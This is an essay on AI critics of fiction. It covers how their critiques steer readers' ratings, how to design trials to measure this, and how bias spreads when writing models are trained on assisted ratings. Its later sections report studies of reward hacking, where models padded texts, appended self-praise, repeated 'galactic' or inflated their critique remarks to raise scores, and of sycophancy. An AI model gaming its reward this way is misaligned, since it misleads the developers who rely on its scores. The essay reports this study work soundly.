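A single critique gives the reader only one side. A second critic could defend the book against the first, so the reader sees that another opinion is possible. According to Okoone's post, the designs that the MIT Solve researchers propose testing include giving reasons for both acceptance and rejection.

*Innovating with Generative AI* suggests a simpler version, in which the AI makes the strongest possible case for an idea before evaluators score it, to counter people's tendency to give too much weight to what could go wrong. That tendency could matter here, because screeners in the MIT Solve experiment were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal when they had the AI's help. A defence of an unusual novel might explain the purpose of its odd structure. It would also steer readers in the book's favour, so a reader comparing two books should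 see a defence of both.

Showing readers opposed arguments seems safer than showing them a single argument, but it may not help much. Jain and colleagues showed some people two full arguments, one that a sentence was accurate and one that it was not. These people did about as well as people who had no help, both where the AI was right and where it was wrong, and may have ignored the arguments. Opposed arguments are more likely to help someone who hasn't read the text, as in the short-story experiments.

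Showing readers one critique that praises a book and another that criticizes it doubles the reading time and can create a false balance. A capable critic can find something good to say about a poor book and something bad to say about an excellent one. If both books receive 500 words of praise and 500 of complaint, the format hides the difference in their quality. Letting either critic concede, or stop after two remarks, would show some of that difference.

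Most remarks do not need a full defence. The second critic could respond only to those that might change the verdict, and only by supplying passages the first critic left out. If it had no reply to the complaint about Tom's hand, that would also help the reader, although it would not prove the first critic right.

### All the remarks or only a few

A long critique can overwhelm the reader's own impressions by repetition, and a short one interferes with them less. But whoever selects the remarks also decides what the reader thinks about, and the reader can't see which remarks were left out.

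Showing only some of the faults can even hide which of two books the critic judged better. Suppose the critic finds eight serious faults in one novel and four in another. If the critique shows at most five per book, the reader sees five and four, and the books look almost equally flawed. If it shows at most three, they look equally flawed. Stating the totals, as in "three of eight serious faults shown", fixes much of this.

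The remarks should also be ordered carefully. Schroeder and colleagues' highlighted labels produced more unanimous agreement than plain text suggestions with the same content, so a remark in a red box at the top may count for more than the same remark further down. The form should never include a prefilled rating. Shi and colleagues found a similar problem when Gemini completed parts of the task in advance. On one factual dataset, it filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

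A reasonable design is to show the few remarks most likely to change the verdict, with merits as well as faults, and keep the rest one click away. If the reader rated the book first, the program could also put remarks about things they hadn't mentioned ahead of those that repeat their own points. This would point them to what they may have missed, but it would favour disagreement by showing them mostly the faults of a book they loved or the merits of one they hated. The reader should therefore know how the program chose the remarks. No experiment described here varied the number of remarks, so the right limit for a novel is still a guess.

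## Testing whether critiques improve judgment when there is no right answer

Experiments could settle how many remarks a reader should see, but only if researchers can tell a better judgment from one that is merely different. Matters of taste have no right answers, so the obvious alternative is to measure inter-rater agreement. However, simple algebra shows that a critique can make readers agree more closely about novels while making their judgments worse.

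### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Assume for now that each novel has a single quality, Q, which is the same for every reader. A reader's rating is Q plus private noise, N, which covers mood, tiredness and missed details and is unrelated from one reader to the next. Across many novels, Q has a variance of 1 and N a variance of 2. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of unrelated quantities add up.)

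An unassisted rating, Q + N, therefore has a variance of 1 + 2 = 3. Two readers have only Q in common, so the correlation between their ratings is the variance they share divided by the variance of one rating:

agreement = 1/3 ≈ 0.33.

The correlation between a rating and quality is their covariance, which is 1, divided by the product of their standard deviations:

accuracy = 1 / (√3 × √1) ≈ 0.58.

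Now give every reader the same critique. The critic's opinion, C, has a variance of 3 and nothing to do with quality. Each reader averages their own rating equally with it, giving (Q + N + C)/2. Halving a number doesn't affect correlations, so we can work with Q + N + C, which has a variance of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Two readers now share both Q and C, with a combined variance of 4:

agreement = 4/6 ≈ 0.67, and accuracy = 1/√6 ≈ 0.41.

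Suppose instead that the critic is as good a judge as one of the readers. Its opinion is Q + M, where M is its own independent noise with a variance of 2. The sum is then 2Q + N + M. Doubling Q multiplies its variance by four, so the total is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, of which two readers share 4 + 2 = 6. The covariance of the sum with quality is 2:

agreement = 6/8 = 0.75, and accuracy = 2/√8 ≈ 0.71.

| | Agreement, same critique | Agreement, different critiques | Accuracy |
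|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Critic unrelated to quality | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Critic as good as a reader | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Agreement at least doubles with either critic, but accuracy falls with one and rises with the other. A researcher who had only the agreement figures couldn't tell which critic the readers had used. The jump in unanimous labels that Schroeder and colleagues recorded could likewise have accompanied either a rise or a fall in accuracy.

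A better test, based on the middle column, is to show two readers critiques of the same novel by different critics whose errors are unrelated. If the critics know nothing about quality, the readers have only Q in common, and their agreement drops to 1/6, or 0.17. If both critics are good, it rises to 4/8, or 0.50. The test fails if the critics share a bias, as two AI models probably do, because that bias would also raise the readers' agreement.

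An experiment with music shows how agreement within a group can differ from agreement across groups. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes how 14,341 people listened to unknown songs from a set of 48 and could download the ones they liked. Some chose independently, while the others were in one of eight "worlds" where they could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. In every world, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than among the independent listeners, which could look like stronger agreement about what was good. But the hits differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

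Download counts are a much cruder influence than a critique. MIT researchers later reanalysed the data and, according to MIT News, found an indicator of quality that was consistent across all the worlds. They thought the sites' layout might explain as much of the unpredictability as social influence did. Neither point makes agreement within one world a measure of quality.

Even a good critic can make the average of several readers' judgments less accurate. Averaging reduces the errors readers make independently, but not the critic's error, which everyone who saw the critique shares. With three readers, the average has an accuracy of 0.77 with or without the critique. With ten, its accuracy is 0.91 without the critique and 0.80 with it.

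### If readers value different things

All these figures depend on the assumption that quality is a single quantity, the same for every reader. That is reasonable for plot contradictions but doubtful for taste, because the model may treat a reader's real preferences, such as a love of slow openings, as noise.

Suppose half of the private variance, 1 out of 2, is stable personal taste. The right target for each reader is then Q plus their own taste. An unassisted rating correlates with that target at 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82, and averaging it with the good critic's rating lowers the correlation to 3/√(8 × 2), or 0.75. The critique therefore moves readers further from their own standard, even though it brings them closer to a shared one. Whether this improves their judgment depends on what the ratings are for, since a prize jury might accept the trade but someone choosing their next novel should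 not.

### A trial with five groups

A proper test needs random assignment, in which a computer decides who sees which critique. If readers chose for themselves, the ones who doubted their own judgment might ask for critiques more often, and the groups would differ before anyone read a remark. Everyone reads the whole novel and rates it from 1 to 10. They then receive one of the following and rate it again:

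- no critique, but the same amount of time to look back through the book
- the real critique, exactly as the critic would normally write it
- a favourable critique of the same book, containing only merits
- an unfavourable critique of the same book, containing only faults
- a critique of another book, with names and telling details changed to fit.

The critiques should have the same length, the same number of remarks and an equally confident tone. Every remark in the slanted critiques should be defensible and come with a verified quotation, so that the slant comes from the choice of remarks rather than from dishonesty. In the critique written about a different book, the researcher replaces the quotations with random passages from the book the reader has just finished, because the original quotations would reveal the mismatch. Afterwards, the researcher should tell participants which kind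 of critique they received.

Steering is the difference between the average final ratings in the favourable and unfavourable groups. If a novel averages 7.0 with the favourable critique and 5.4 with the unfavourable one, steering is 1.6 points. This is easier to interpret as a share of the gap between the critiques. Suppose people who see only the critiques guess that the writer of the favourable one would rate the book 8 and the writer of the unfavourable one would rate it 4. The gap is then 4 points, and steering is 40% of it. The figure was 50% in the algebra above, where readers gave their own opinion and the critic's equal weight.

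Comparing the real critique with no critique measures the critique's overall effect on ratings, which is worth knowing for other reasons. It doesn't measure steering, because if the critic happens to share the average reader's opinion, the average rating won't change, even if the critique could easily have swayed someone who disagreed.

Some difference between the groups given slanted critiques is legitimate, because each group learns different true things about the book. The critique of another book serves as a control, since its remarks have no basis in the novel and a reader who checks them should mostly ignore them. If they lower ratings by half a point, readers are responding to the existence or tone of criticism.

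The group without a critique must also rate the book twice, so that the researcher can separate the critique's effect from the effect of being asked again. The trial needs many novels, and several independently written critiques of each, because one book or one eloquent remark could otherwise produce the whole result.

This version tests whether critiques help people who have finished a book. To test whether critiques can replace reading, the researcher would give every group about seventy minutes with the novel and compare them with people who read all of it.

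### Adding questions with known answers

A researcher can score one part of the trial by planting flaws in the novels. Suppose each novel contains six planted contradictions. The researcher includes three of them in the real critique, along with three false reports, such as a claim that Tom uses two hands in a scene where he uses one. At the end, readers with and without the critique judge twelve statements: the six real contradictions and six false ones, including the three from the critique.

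Readers who check the critique will accept more of the real contradictions than unassisted readers do, while readers who trust it blindly will also accept more of the false ones. The critique also leaves out three real contradictions. If assisted readers notice fewer of these than unassisted readers do, the critique has narrowed their attention. Because the test adds false reports, its result describes a critic slightly less reliable than the real one.

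A critic that helps people find contradictions in a novel may not help them with questions of taste, because it may be good at tracking facts but poor at judging how a sentence sounds. And a reader who has found every contradiction still has to decide how much they matter.

The trial can also test whether readers trust the critic's opinions more after confirming the flaws it points out. Half the readers, chosen at random, check the flaws before they see any opinions. If steering is larger in that half, the critic's accuracy about facts is making readers trust its opinions more.

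### A full-reading panel

For the remaining questions, a researcher needs a substitute for a right answer. The most direct choice is a full-reading panel, which measures what a particular group of people think of a book when nobody has influenced them. Under the assumptions of the first model, the average of ten such readers correlates with quality at 0.91. Ten readings of a 90,000-word novel take about 58 hours.

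The panel's average score can hide divided tastes. An assisted reader who gives a novel 6 looks perfectly accurate even if half the panel gave it 9 and half gave it 3. Researchers should therefore report the spread of the panel's scores and compare each reader with the panel members who rated other books most similarly.

Measuring accuracy against a panel's ratings can also penalise a reader for noticing more. If nine of the ten panel members missed that the letter burned in chapter 6, a reader who learned this from a critique and lowered their rating will seem to have become less accurate. One remedy is to show the panel a list of confirmed contradictions, without opinions, and ask for a second rating.

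Even expert panels respond to things that have nothing to do with merit. In the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium, finalists play in random order. *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (Ginsburgh, 2003) reports that among 132 finalists, those who played on the first evening, or first on any evening, were less likely to finish near the top. Panel members should therefore each read the novels in a different random order.

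### The same reader, later

Asking readers to rate a novel again a few weeks after they read a critique shows whether any change in their judgment lasted. If someone lowers their rating from 7 to 5 on the day they read the critique but returns to 7 two weeks later, the critique probably just changed their mood temporarily.

Readers' ratings drift even without a critique. *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* reports that people of all ages were relatively inconsistent in their preferences over two weeks, though much more consistent than chance. If taste in fiction drifts as much, a change from 5 to 7 after a critique means little on its own, and the researcher has to compare it with the drift among readers who never saw one.

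A lasting change in a reader's rating doesn't prove that the critique improved their judgment. The reader may remember the word "overwritten" from the critique long after forgetting the prose. Asking them to reread two chapters before the later rating would reduce this problem, because they could then draw on the prose as well as the remembered word.

### Prizes and sales

Researchers can get data on prizes and sales for free, but these data measure the decisions of juries and markets. Ginsburgh compared 14 Booker Prize winners with the other books on their shortlists, using the number of editions published 11 to 20 years later as a sign of lasting quality. The winner came out ahead in three cases, a shortlisted rival did in nine, and two were ties. Shortlists had about five books including the winner, so if coming out ahead meant beating every rival, winners picked at random would also have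 done so in about three cases. By this measure, the juries' final choices were not visibly better than chance, though the shortlisted books may still be better than those left out.

The later editions are an imperfect standard because publishers have commercial reasons for keeping a book in print. Long survival can also make further survival more likely. The psychologist James Cutting found that students preferred lesser-known paintings more often after repeated exposure to them and concluded that exposure explains much about which works become classics.

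Prizes also change the reader ratings that a researcher might use to check the prizes. Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey compared Goodreads ratings for 32 pairs of books, in which one book had won a major prize and the other had only been nominated. Chicago Booth, the business school where Sharkey worked, reports that readers rated the winners lower after the award. The ratings fell by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, according to the newspaper Dawn, while University of Chicago Magazine's *Reading into reviews* notes that ratings of the shortlisted books stayed fairly steady for two years. The winners' ratings probably fell because a prize attracts people who wouldn't normally choose such a book.

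Sales have the same weakness the music experiment showed. When buyers can see what others have bought, an early lead can grow for reasons unrelated to the book, and marketing adds to this effect.

How good a critic appears can also depend on what is substituted for a right answer. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including short stories. It compared models that predicted people's preferences using only criteria that can be put into words, such as "the rhythm holds when read aloud", with models that also used the full text. For expert "best of" lists of fiction, the stated criteria alone predicted preferences as well as the full text did. For stories rated by crowds of readers, the criteria alone achieved only 57% of the full-text model's improvement over chance.

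A critique contains only what can be put into words. It could therefore seem complete when compared with an editor's list, but seem to miss almost half of what people respond to when compared with readers' votes. These results concern models' predictions and short texts, so the proportions may be quite different for readers of novels. They are still a reason to report results for more than one substitute for a right answer.

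### Readers' own endorsement, and the effect of reflection

The last option is to ask readers, after they have checked the quotations, whether they stand by their new rating and which remark changed their mind. This measures whether the change holds up under their own scrutiny, which matters when the goal is to help each reader reach a better-informed verdict.

However, readers also endorse ratings that a critique has persuaded them to give. The groups given slanted critiques provide a check on this. If 85% of readers in both groups stand by their ratings, even though the favourable critique raised ratings and the unfavourable one lowered them, the researcher can't use endorsement to judge which ratings are better.

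Asking people for reasons may also change their judgment. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams. Those who analysed why they felt the way they did agreed less with experts' ratings than those who only rated the jams. *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) reports five experiments in which deliberation made people's preferences less consistent. Judging a novel is very different from rating jam and gives people more to reason about, but neither result supports the assumption that deliberation automatically improves judgment.

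*Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (Sathya, Huang and Cheng, 2026) directly examined reflection on stories, without giving readers a critique or an opinion. In the experiment, 115 people each read one of twelve stories of about 400 words, written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a surreal, clinical, melancholic or witty tone. They rated the story's creativity from 1 to 7, answered questions about eleven aspects such as plot, surprise and empathy, and then rated its creativity again.

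After the questions, ratings of the clinical stories rose by 0.30 points on average, and ratings of the melancholic ones fell by 0.21. The weight of emotional and intellectual resonance in judgments of creativity fell from 31% to 22%, while the weight of technical qualities such as coherence and style rose from 30% to 37%. Sathya and colleagues interpret this shift as analysis displacing an emotional response.

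They also report that reflection substantially altered inter-rater agreement, but their evidence for this is weaker. Readers disagreed less about stories with higher average ratings, and the correlation between average and spread was −0.71 before the questions and −0.74 after them. The correlation barely changed, and it doesn't measure whether readers moved closer together. It is also partly arithmetic, because ratings that average 6 on a seven-point scale have little room to spread.

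The changes in ratings need caution too. No control group rated the stories twice without answering the questions, and the second rating question was whether people "still" considered the story creative. With only about 29 readers per tone, chance alone would typically move a group's average by about 0.19 points if individual changes had a standard deviation of one point.

Questions that contained no opinion shifted the gap between clinical and melancholic stories by half a point. If that effect is real, even a neutral critique could favour one kind of novel by directing attention to what is easy to analyse. The trial could add a sixth group that answers neutral questions about the book but sees no critique. Comparing this group with the one that gets neither questions nor a critique would show how much of the effect comes from reflection alone.

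### One trial, three possible outcomes

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher runs the trial on 20 novels. The no-critique and real-critique groups each provide 300 ratings, and the other three groups provide 100 each. A separate panel of ten people reads each novel. At 260 words a minute, the raters and the panel would read for about 6,300 hours in total.

The groups differ in size because steering can be detected with fewer ratings than a change in accuracy. With 100 ratings in each slanted group and a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the margin of error on steering is about half a point. Accuracy is measured by correlation with the panel, which is a less precise estimate. A rise from 0.53 to 0.65 would probably be distinguishable from chance with 300 ratings in each group, but not with 100.

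The table shows final ratings. The last four rows compare readers who had no critique with readers who had the real one.

| Invented results | No critique | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, real critique | 6.4 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Average rating, favourable critique | – | 6.6 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Average rating, unfavourable critique | – | 6.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Average rating, another book's critique | – | 6.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
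| Steering | – | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Real contradictions accepted | 30% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| False contradictions accepted | 10% | 10% | 35% | 12% |
| Inter-rater agreement | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with the panel | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Agreement rises in every case. In outcome A, the critique mostly helps people notice more in the novels. They recognise more real contradictions without accepting more false ones, and their ratings come closer to the panel's. Steering is 6.6 − 6.2 = 0.4 points, within the margin of error. The average rating hardly changes, because noticing more raises the ratings of some novels and lowers those of others.

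In outcome B, readers are following the critic. Steering is 2.1 points, readers accept a third of the false contradictions, and another book's critique lowers their ratings by half a point. Their ratings still match the panel's as well as in outcome A because this critic's opinions resemble the panel's, so a comparison with the panel alone would miss the problem. Agreement among readers also shows it. If their errors were independent, a correlation of 0.65 with the panel would go with agreement of about 0.50, as it does in outcome A. Agreement is higher in outcome B because readers took on the critic's errors. A developer could instead collect unassisted ratings and average them with the critic's score afterwards, which would keep the two opinions separate.

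In outcome C, the critique helps people judge facts but not taste. They check the reported contradictions carefully and reject nearly all the false ones, but slanted critiques shift their ratings by 1.9 points, and their ratings drift away from the panel's. The natural response is to keep the list of contradictions and drop the opinions, but outcome C could also mean that the critique showed readers something the panel had missed.

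### When a critique teaches

Good criticism is supposed to change taste. Suppose a reader finds the two brothers' scenes dull until a critic points out that one of them stops locking his door in chapter 19. The reader rereads the scenes, sees trust growing in details that had seemed like padding, and raises the rating from 5 to 8. Counting that increase as steering would treat a strength of the critique as a flaw. It would also treat the reader's first reaction as the true one, even though the reader had missed something.

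The objection is sound, so a rating difference alone doesn't show that a critique is bad. But teaching and steering should differ in other ways.

One is that a taught reader responds to merit as well as to praise. Meskin, Moore and colleagues describe a relevant experiment on the blog of Oxford University Press (2013). They repeatedly showed people paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and by Thomas Kinkade, whose sentimental landscapes most critics dismiss. If familiarity alone created liking, both should have gained. Instead people liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them more often, which didn't happen with Millais. Over 100 students took part, including a control group that hadn't seen the paintings beforehand, according to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*

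The experiment used paintings and no critiques, and interpreting its results requires assuming that Millais is the better painter. A version for fiction could avoid that assumption by using a good novel and a deliberately damaged copy, as in the test for flattery, with equally warm critiques of each. If ratings rise by a point for both versions, the critiques' warmth caused the increase. If they rise by a point for only the intact novel, readers are taking the book's quality into account.

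What readers learn from critiques should also carry over to books the critic has never mentioned. After reading several critiques that discuss dialogue, readers could compare an unfamiliar chapter with an altered version in which every character speaks alike, without any help. If 75% of them prefer the intact version, compared with 60% of people who never saw the critiques, they have learned to notice when characters sound alike. If they only rate both versions lower, they have become harsher. The comparison is needed because readers who have absorbed a critic's prejudice, such as a dislike of adjectives, will apply it to every novel they read.

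The researcher can also separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the authority behind it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) did this with AI models, which may change an answer to please a user or because the user's opinion is reasonable evidence. It compared a model's answers when the model received only neutral evidence, when an unnamed third party held an opinion, and when the user held that opinion. If the model moved further toward the user's opinion than toward the third party's, the difference counted as sycophancy. A similar trial could show three groups of readers the same passages, the first with no verdict, the second with another reader's verdict and the third with the AI critic's.

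Atwell and colleagues also check whether a change of belief follows from the model's own estimates by Bayes' rule, which needs no answer key. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that most of the panel will consider the detective's twist fair. The critique then quotes the passages about the burned letter. The reader estimates that one would find passages like these in 30% of novels with a fair twist and 60% of novels with an unfair one. The new estimate should be

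(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

If readers' estimates drop to about 43% after they see the passages, they are using their own understanding of the evidence. If the estimates drop to 25% once the critic adds that the twist is "a cheat", the other 18 points come from the verdict. Some of that further drop could still be reasonable if the critic has often predicted the panel correctly, so readers should know its record before they begin. The calculation tests only whether a reader's beliefs are consistent with one another, and a reader who misunderstands the passages can pass it.

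## Training writing models on critique-assisted ratings

An AI critic that steers a reader distorts that reader's rating of a novel. If developers train a writing model on thousands of such ratings, the critic's biases can also shape the novels the model writes.

### How a critic's preference reaches the next novel

Suppose an AI critic's critiques are slightly negative about twists with little preparation, and readers see those critiques while rating AI-written mysteries. This preference could spread in five steps.

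1. The critic objects whenever a single line prepares the twist, like the housekeeper's remark in chapter 22. Some readers who had enjoyed the subtlety lower their ratings.
2. The reward model learns from these ratings that mysteries with repeated clues are better. It never receives the critiques, so it can't separate the readers' own preferences from the critic's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes repeated clues more common. The housekeeper now mentions copying letters in chapters 9, 15, 22 and 30.
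4. Readers rate the new novels with the same critic's help, and it no longer objects. Ratings rise, which looks like progress even if the twists have become easy to guess.
5. Developers may update the critic on the new novels and their ratings.

Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem, because a preference that readers all picked up from one critic doesn't average out.

### Selecting for quality and for bias

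A simple model shows how much this matters. Let

rating = quality + k × bias,

where bias is the part of the critic's opinion that has nothing to do with quality. Quality and bias vary independently from text to text, each with a variance of 1. The number k measures how strongly the bias affects ratings. If readers who judge accurately on their own move halfway toward the critic's opinion, k is 0.5. If they defer to it completely, k is 1. A value of 2 would require complete deference to a critic whose bias varies twice as much as quality does.

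If ratings follow a bell curve, the 5% of texts with the highest ratings average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean rating. The rating has a variance of 1 + k², so when developers keep only those texts, average quality rises by 2.06 / √(1 + k²) and average bias by k times that amount.

| k | Rise in quality | Rise in bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.06 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
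| 2 | 0.92 | 1.84 |

With moderate steering (k = 0.5), a single round of selection still achieves almost 90% of the possible quality gain, but it also moves the texts nearly a full standard deviation toward whatever the critic happens to favor.

Quality always rises in this model, however strict the selection. It can fall only if the favoured feature is harmful in large amounts. This is plausible in fiction, where one reminder of a clue may help but ten would spoil the book. Suppose k is 1 and the feature lowers true quality by 0.2 × bias², a loss not reflected in the ratings. After each round, the writing model produces new texts that match the selected ones on average and vary as much as the original texts did.

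| Round | Rise in average rating since the start | Change in true quality since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | +1.03 |
| 2 | 5.8 | +1.22 |
| 3 | 8.8 | +0.55 |
| 4 | 11.7 | −0.97 |

The ratings rise steadily, but true quality peaks in the second round and ends below its starting level. Only the shape of the curve matters here, because real training adjusts a model gradually instead of keeping the top 5%.

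### What updating the critic does

The effect of the fifth step depends on which ratings the developers use. Suppose readers move halfway toward the critic's opinion and the developers retrain the critic to predict the assisted ratings. Half of the critic's bias remains after one update and a quarter after two, because the ratings still partly reflect the readers' own judgment. Retraining on unassisted ratings would remove the bias in one update. The loop therefore doesn't have to amplify a bias as long as readers keep some independent judgment, but the bias never shrinks if they defer completely.

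This calculation assumes that the new novels still differ in the relevant way. If 99 of 100 mysteries repeat their clues, the ratings contain almost no evidence about whether a single subtle line would work better. The developers could also miss the problem when testing the updated critic, because assisted ratings make a critic look more accurate than it is.

### Writing models that exploited their scorers

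Reward hacking means that a model raises its score without doing the task better. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured two forms of it in mostly Chinese writing: padding, and praise that a model appends to its own work. They trained one version of a base model with an ordinary reward model. They trained another version of the same base model, called Writing-Zero, with a judge that compares two texts, critiques them and then scores both.

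| Model | Average length | Average length of self-justification |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 1,872 | 417 |
| Writing-Zero | 1,292 | 58 |
| A separate model trained on example texts only | 1,251 | 125 |

Self-justification was equivalent to 22% of the average response from the model trained with the ordinary reward model, compared with about 4% for Writing-Zero. Some of that model's responses also degenerated into gibberish. Yet it scored 8.87 on a public writing benchmark, the highest in the comparison. A separate evaluation model that Jia and colleagues trained on human judgments gave it 2.83 and Writing-Zero 3.84. An outside test can therefore have the same weakness that a writing model has learned to exploit in its reward model.

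The ordinary reward model had also seemed the better judge before training. On one set of creative writing, it picked the text people preferred 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the judge that wrote critiques. A scorer's accuracy on existing texts doesn't show how reliable it will be once a writing model is trained to raise its scores.

The result is encouraging for written critiques, but the two versions also used different training algorithms, so the critiques may not explain the whole difference. The human evidence is also limited. People compared versions of another model, Writing-R1, on 166 requests. They preferred the version trained with the critique-writing judge in 28 cases and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 18, a split that could easily arise by chance. They called the other 120 ties.

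*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer training run, in which a model was trained to write short stories. The reward model came from LitBench and had learned from Reddit users' votes. The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the stories' score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and ended at 54.8. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

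The highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck, so some decline from the peak is expected. But the average over the later checkpoints was also lower, at 56.0, and noise does not easily explain the spread of "galactic".

Baldo and colleagues then tried adding penalties during training. Every five steps, a large AI model read 32 recent stories with their scores and looked for flaws that the reward model seemed to score highly. It could add one penalty at a time. A smaller model checked every story against the list, and each match lowered the reward by half a point. The fifteen penalties covered faults such as excessive length, plots that escalate to a cosmic scale, and sceptics who change their minds at once. With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5.

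This gain warrants caution because the AI model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmark. It may simply have preferred stories that avoided the faults it had listed. Baldo and colleagues had two other AI models re-rate the conversations in a parallel experiment on counselling, and both sets of ratings showed the same pattern. They report no such check for the stories, which no human readers judged.

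The penalties can also push a model toward a particular taste. One applies to stories in which the world serves as a metaphor for human emotion, a device many admired novels use. A model trained to avoid everything on such a list may also lose qualities that readers enjoy but never mention.

To stop the exploitation in the counselling experiment, Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model with about 15,000 added pairs that contrasted good replies with replies showing the faults they had found. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% compared with 78.5%), and the counselling model still learned to exploit it, mostly through different faults. If a literary critic is updated to stop asking for repeated clues, the writing model will therefore probably learn to exploit another weakness.

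### Which weakness a model finds first

A critic may have dozens of weaknesses, and a writing model will not find them all at once. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose predicting which one it will find first by multiplying how often the model already produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

Suppose a critic overrates 90% of stories that end with a dream, but the writing model ends only one story in 1,000 that way. The critic also overrates 30% of stories that end with a long moral, and 5% of the model's stories do. In a batch of 500 stories, the critic will overrate an average of 0.45 stories with dream endings (500 × 0.001 × 0.9) and 7.5 with long morals (500 × 0.05 × 0.3). Training should therefore reinforce the morals first, even though the critic is three times as likely to overrate a story with a dream ending.

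Exploitation occurred in 12 runs of the main experiments. The first exploited pattern could be identified from the product in all 12, but from the judge's error rate alone in 6. The experiments used a small model answering maths problems, with patterns that the researchers had planted in its training data. When the patterns were not planted, they were so rare that no exploitation occurred within 300 steps.

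Exploitation also appeared only on hard problems. The training method rewards each answer relative to other answers to the same problem, so a wrongly accepted answer gains more when few others succeed. It is unknown whether a request for a whole novel behaves like a hard problem, because ratings of novels are not simply right or wrong. The practical lesson is to test a critic on the writing model's own output as well as on planted flaws. The prediction covers only the first pattern, and in several runs another later took over.

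### A critic that learned to write too many remarks

Training can distort the critic as well. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained AI critics to compare two answers and explain their choice. Models often choose correctly for bad reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the answer people preferred, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. So the researchers also rewarded their critics for making the same points as human critiques.

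The first training reward was recall, the share of the points made by humans that the critic also covers. The critic learned to produce far too many remarks. Its reward rose during training, but it became worse at choosing between answers.

Suppose a human critique of a story makes three points. One critic makes three remarks and matches two of the points, while another makes twenty remarks and matches all three.

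| | 3 remarks, 2 matches | 20 remarks, 3 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 67% | 100% |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |
| F1 (combines both) | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The long list scores higher than the short one on recall but lower on F1. Wang and colleagues switched to F1, but after extended training the critic began repeating identical remarks. They fixed this by having the model that compared the critiques check for repetition first.

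Recall had looked like an excellent choice before training. In a test on 49 examples, it distinguished sound critiques from flawed ones more accurately than any other measure when the strongest model applied it. Like the ordinary reward model in Jia and colleagues' study, it worked well on existing texts but failed once a model could get a higher score by exploiting its weakness.

The final method improved a small critic's accuracy by about two percentage points on average over seven tests. On the one test of story pairs, accuracy rose only from 65.4% to 65.8%. Matching human critiques may therefore help less with judging fiction than with other tasks, though a difference this small is weak evidence either way.

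Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict how closely a critique would match a human one. When trained only once, this scorer became less accurate as the critic model's writing changed, but it stayed accurate when they kept updating it with new critiques and human comparisons. A model that critiques fiction probably needs similar updates as the writing model changes, ideally with new unassisted human judgments.

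### Evidence that the loop need not run away

Models trained with an AI judge can produce texts that people like. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the New Year. An AI judge labelled each greeting good or bad according to written principles. Human evaluators then scored greetings for language, creativity, emotion, cultural fit and content. A greeting counted as "excellent" if its weighted score was at least 2 out of 3.

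| Share rated excellent by people | Common greetings | Ordinary greetings |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Trained on example greetings only | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Trained with the AI judge only | 95.0% | 92.4% |

Training on examples, without the judge, achieved most of this improvement, and training with the judge did five or six percentage points better. The judge's verdicts stayed close to the human ones. Before training, it rated 1.6 points fewer of the common greetings excellent than people did. After training, it rated 96.6% of them excellent, 1.6 points more than people did. The shift is in the direction that reward hacking would produce, but it is small.

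A person can check a short greeting in seconds. People also rated each greeting separately, so their ratings would not show whether the model had started writing the same greeting for everyone.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model favor predictable writing when it serves as a judge. Such a judge would reward the same narrowing that training had caused in the model's writing.

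One study followed two families of small open models through their successive stages of training. Models at each stage wrote very short stories from ten prompts and judged pairs of stories written by the other family. Another model measured how predictable each story was by recording the probability of each successive word fragment. By this measure, training made one family's stories 7% to 9% less surprising and the other's 24% to 25% less surprising.

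Training hardly changed which stories the judges preferred. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story in a pair grew by as much as one percentage point. The experiment used only ten prompts, so it could have missed a larger change, but probably not one above about five points, even for the pairs that differed most.

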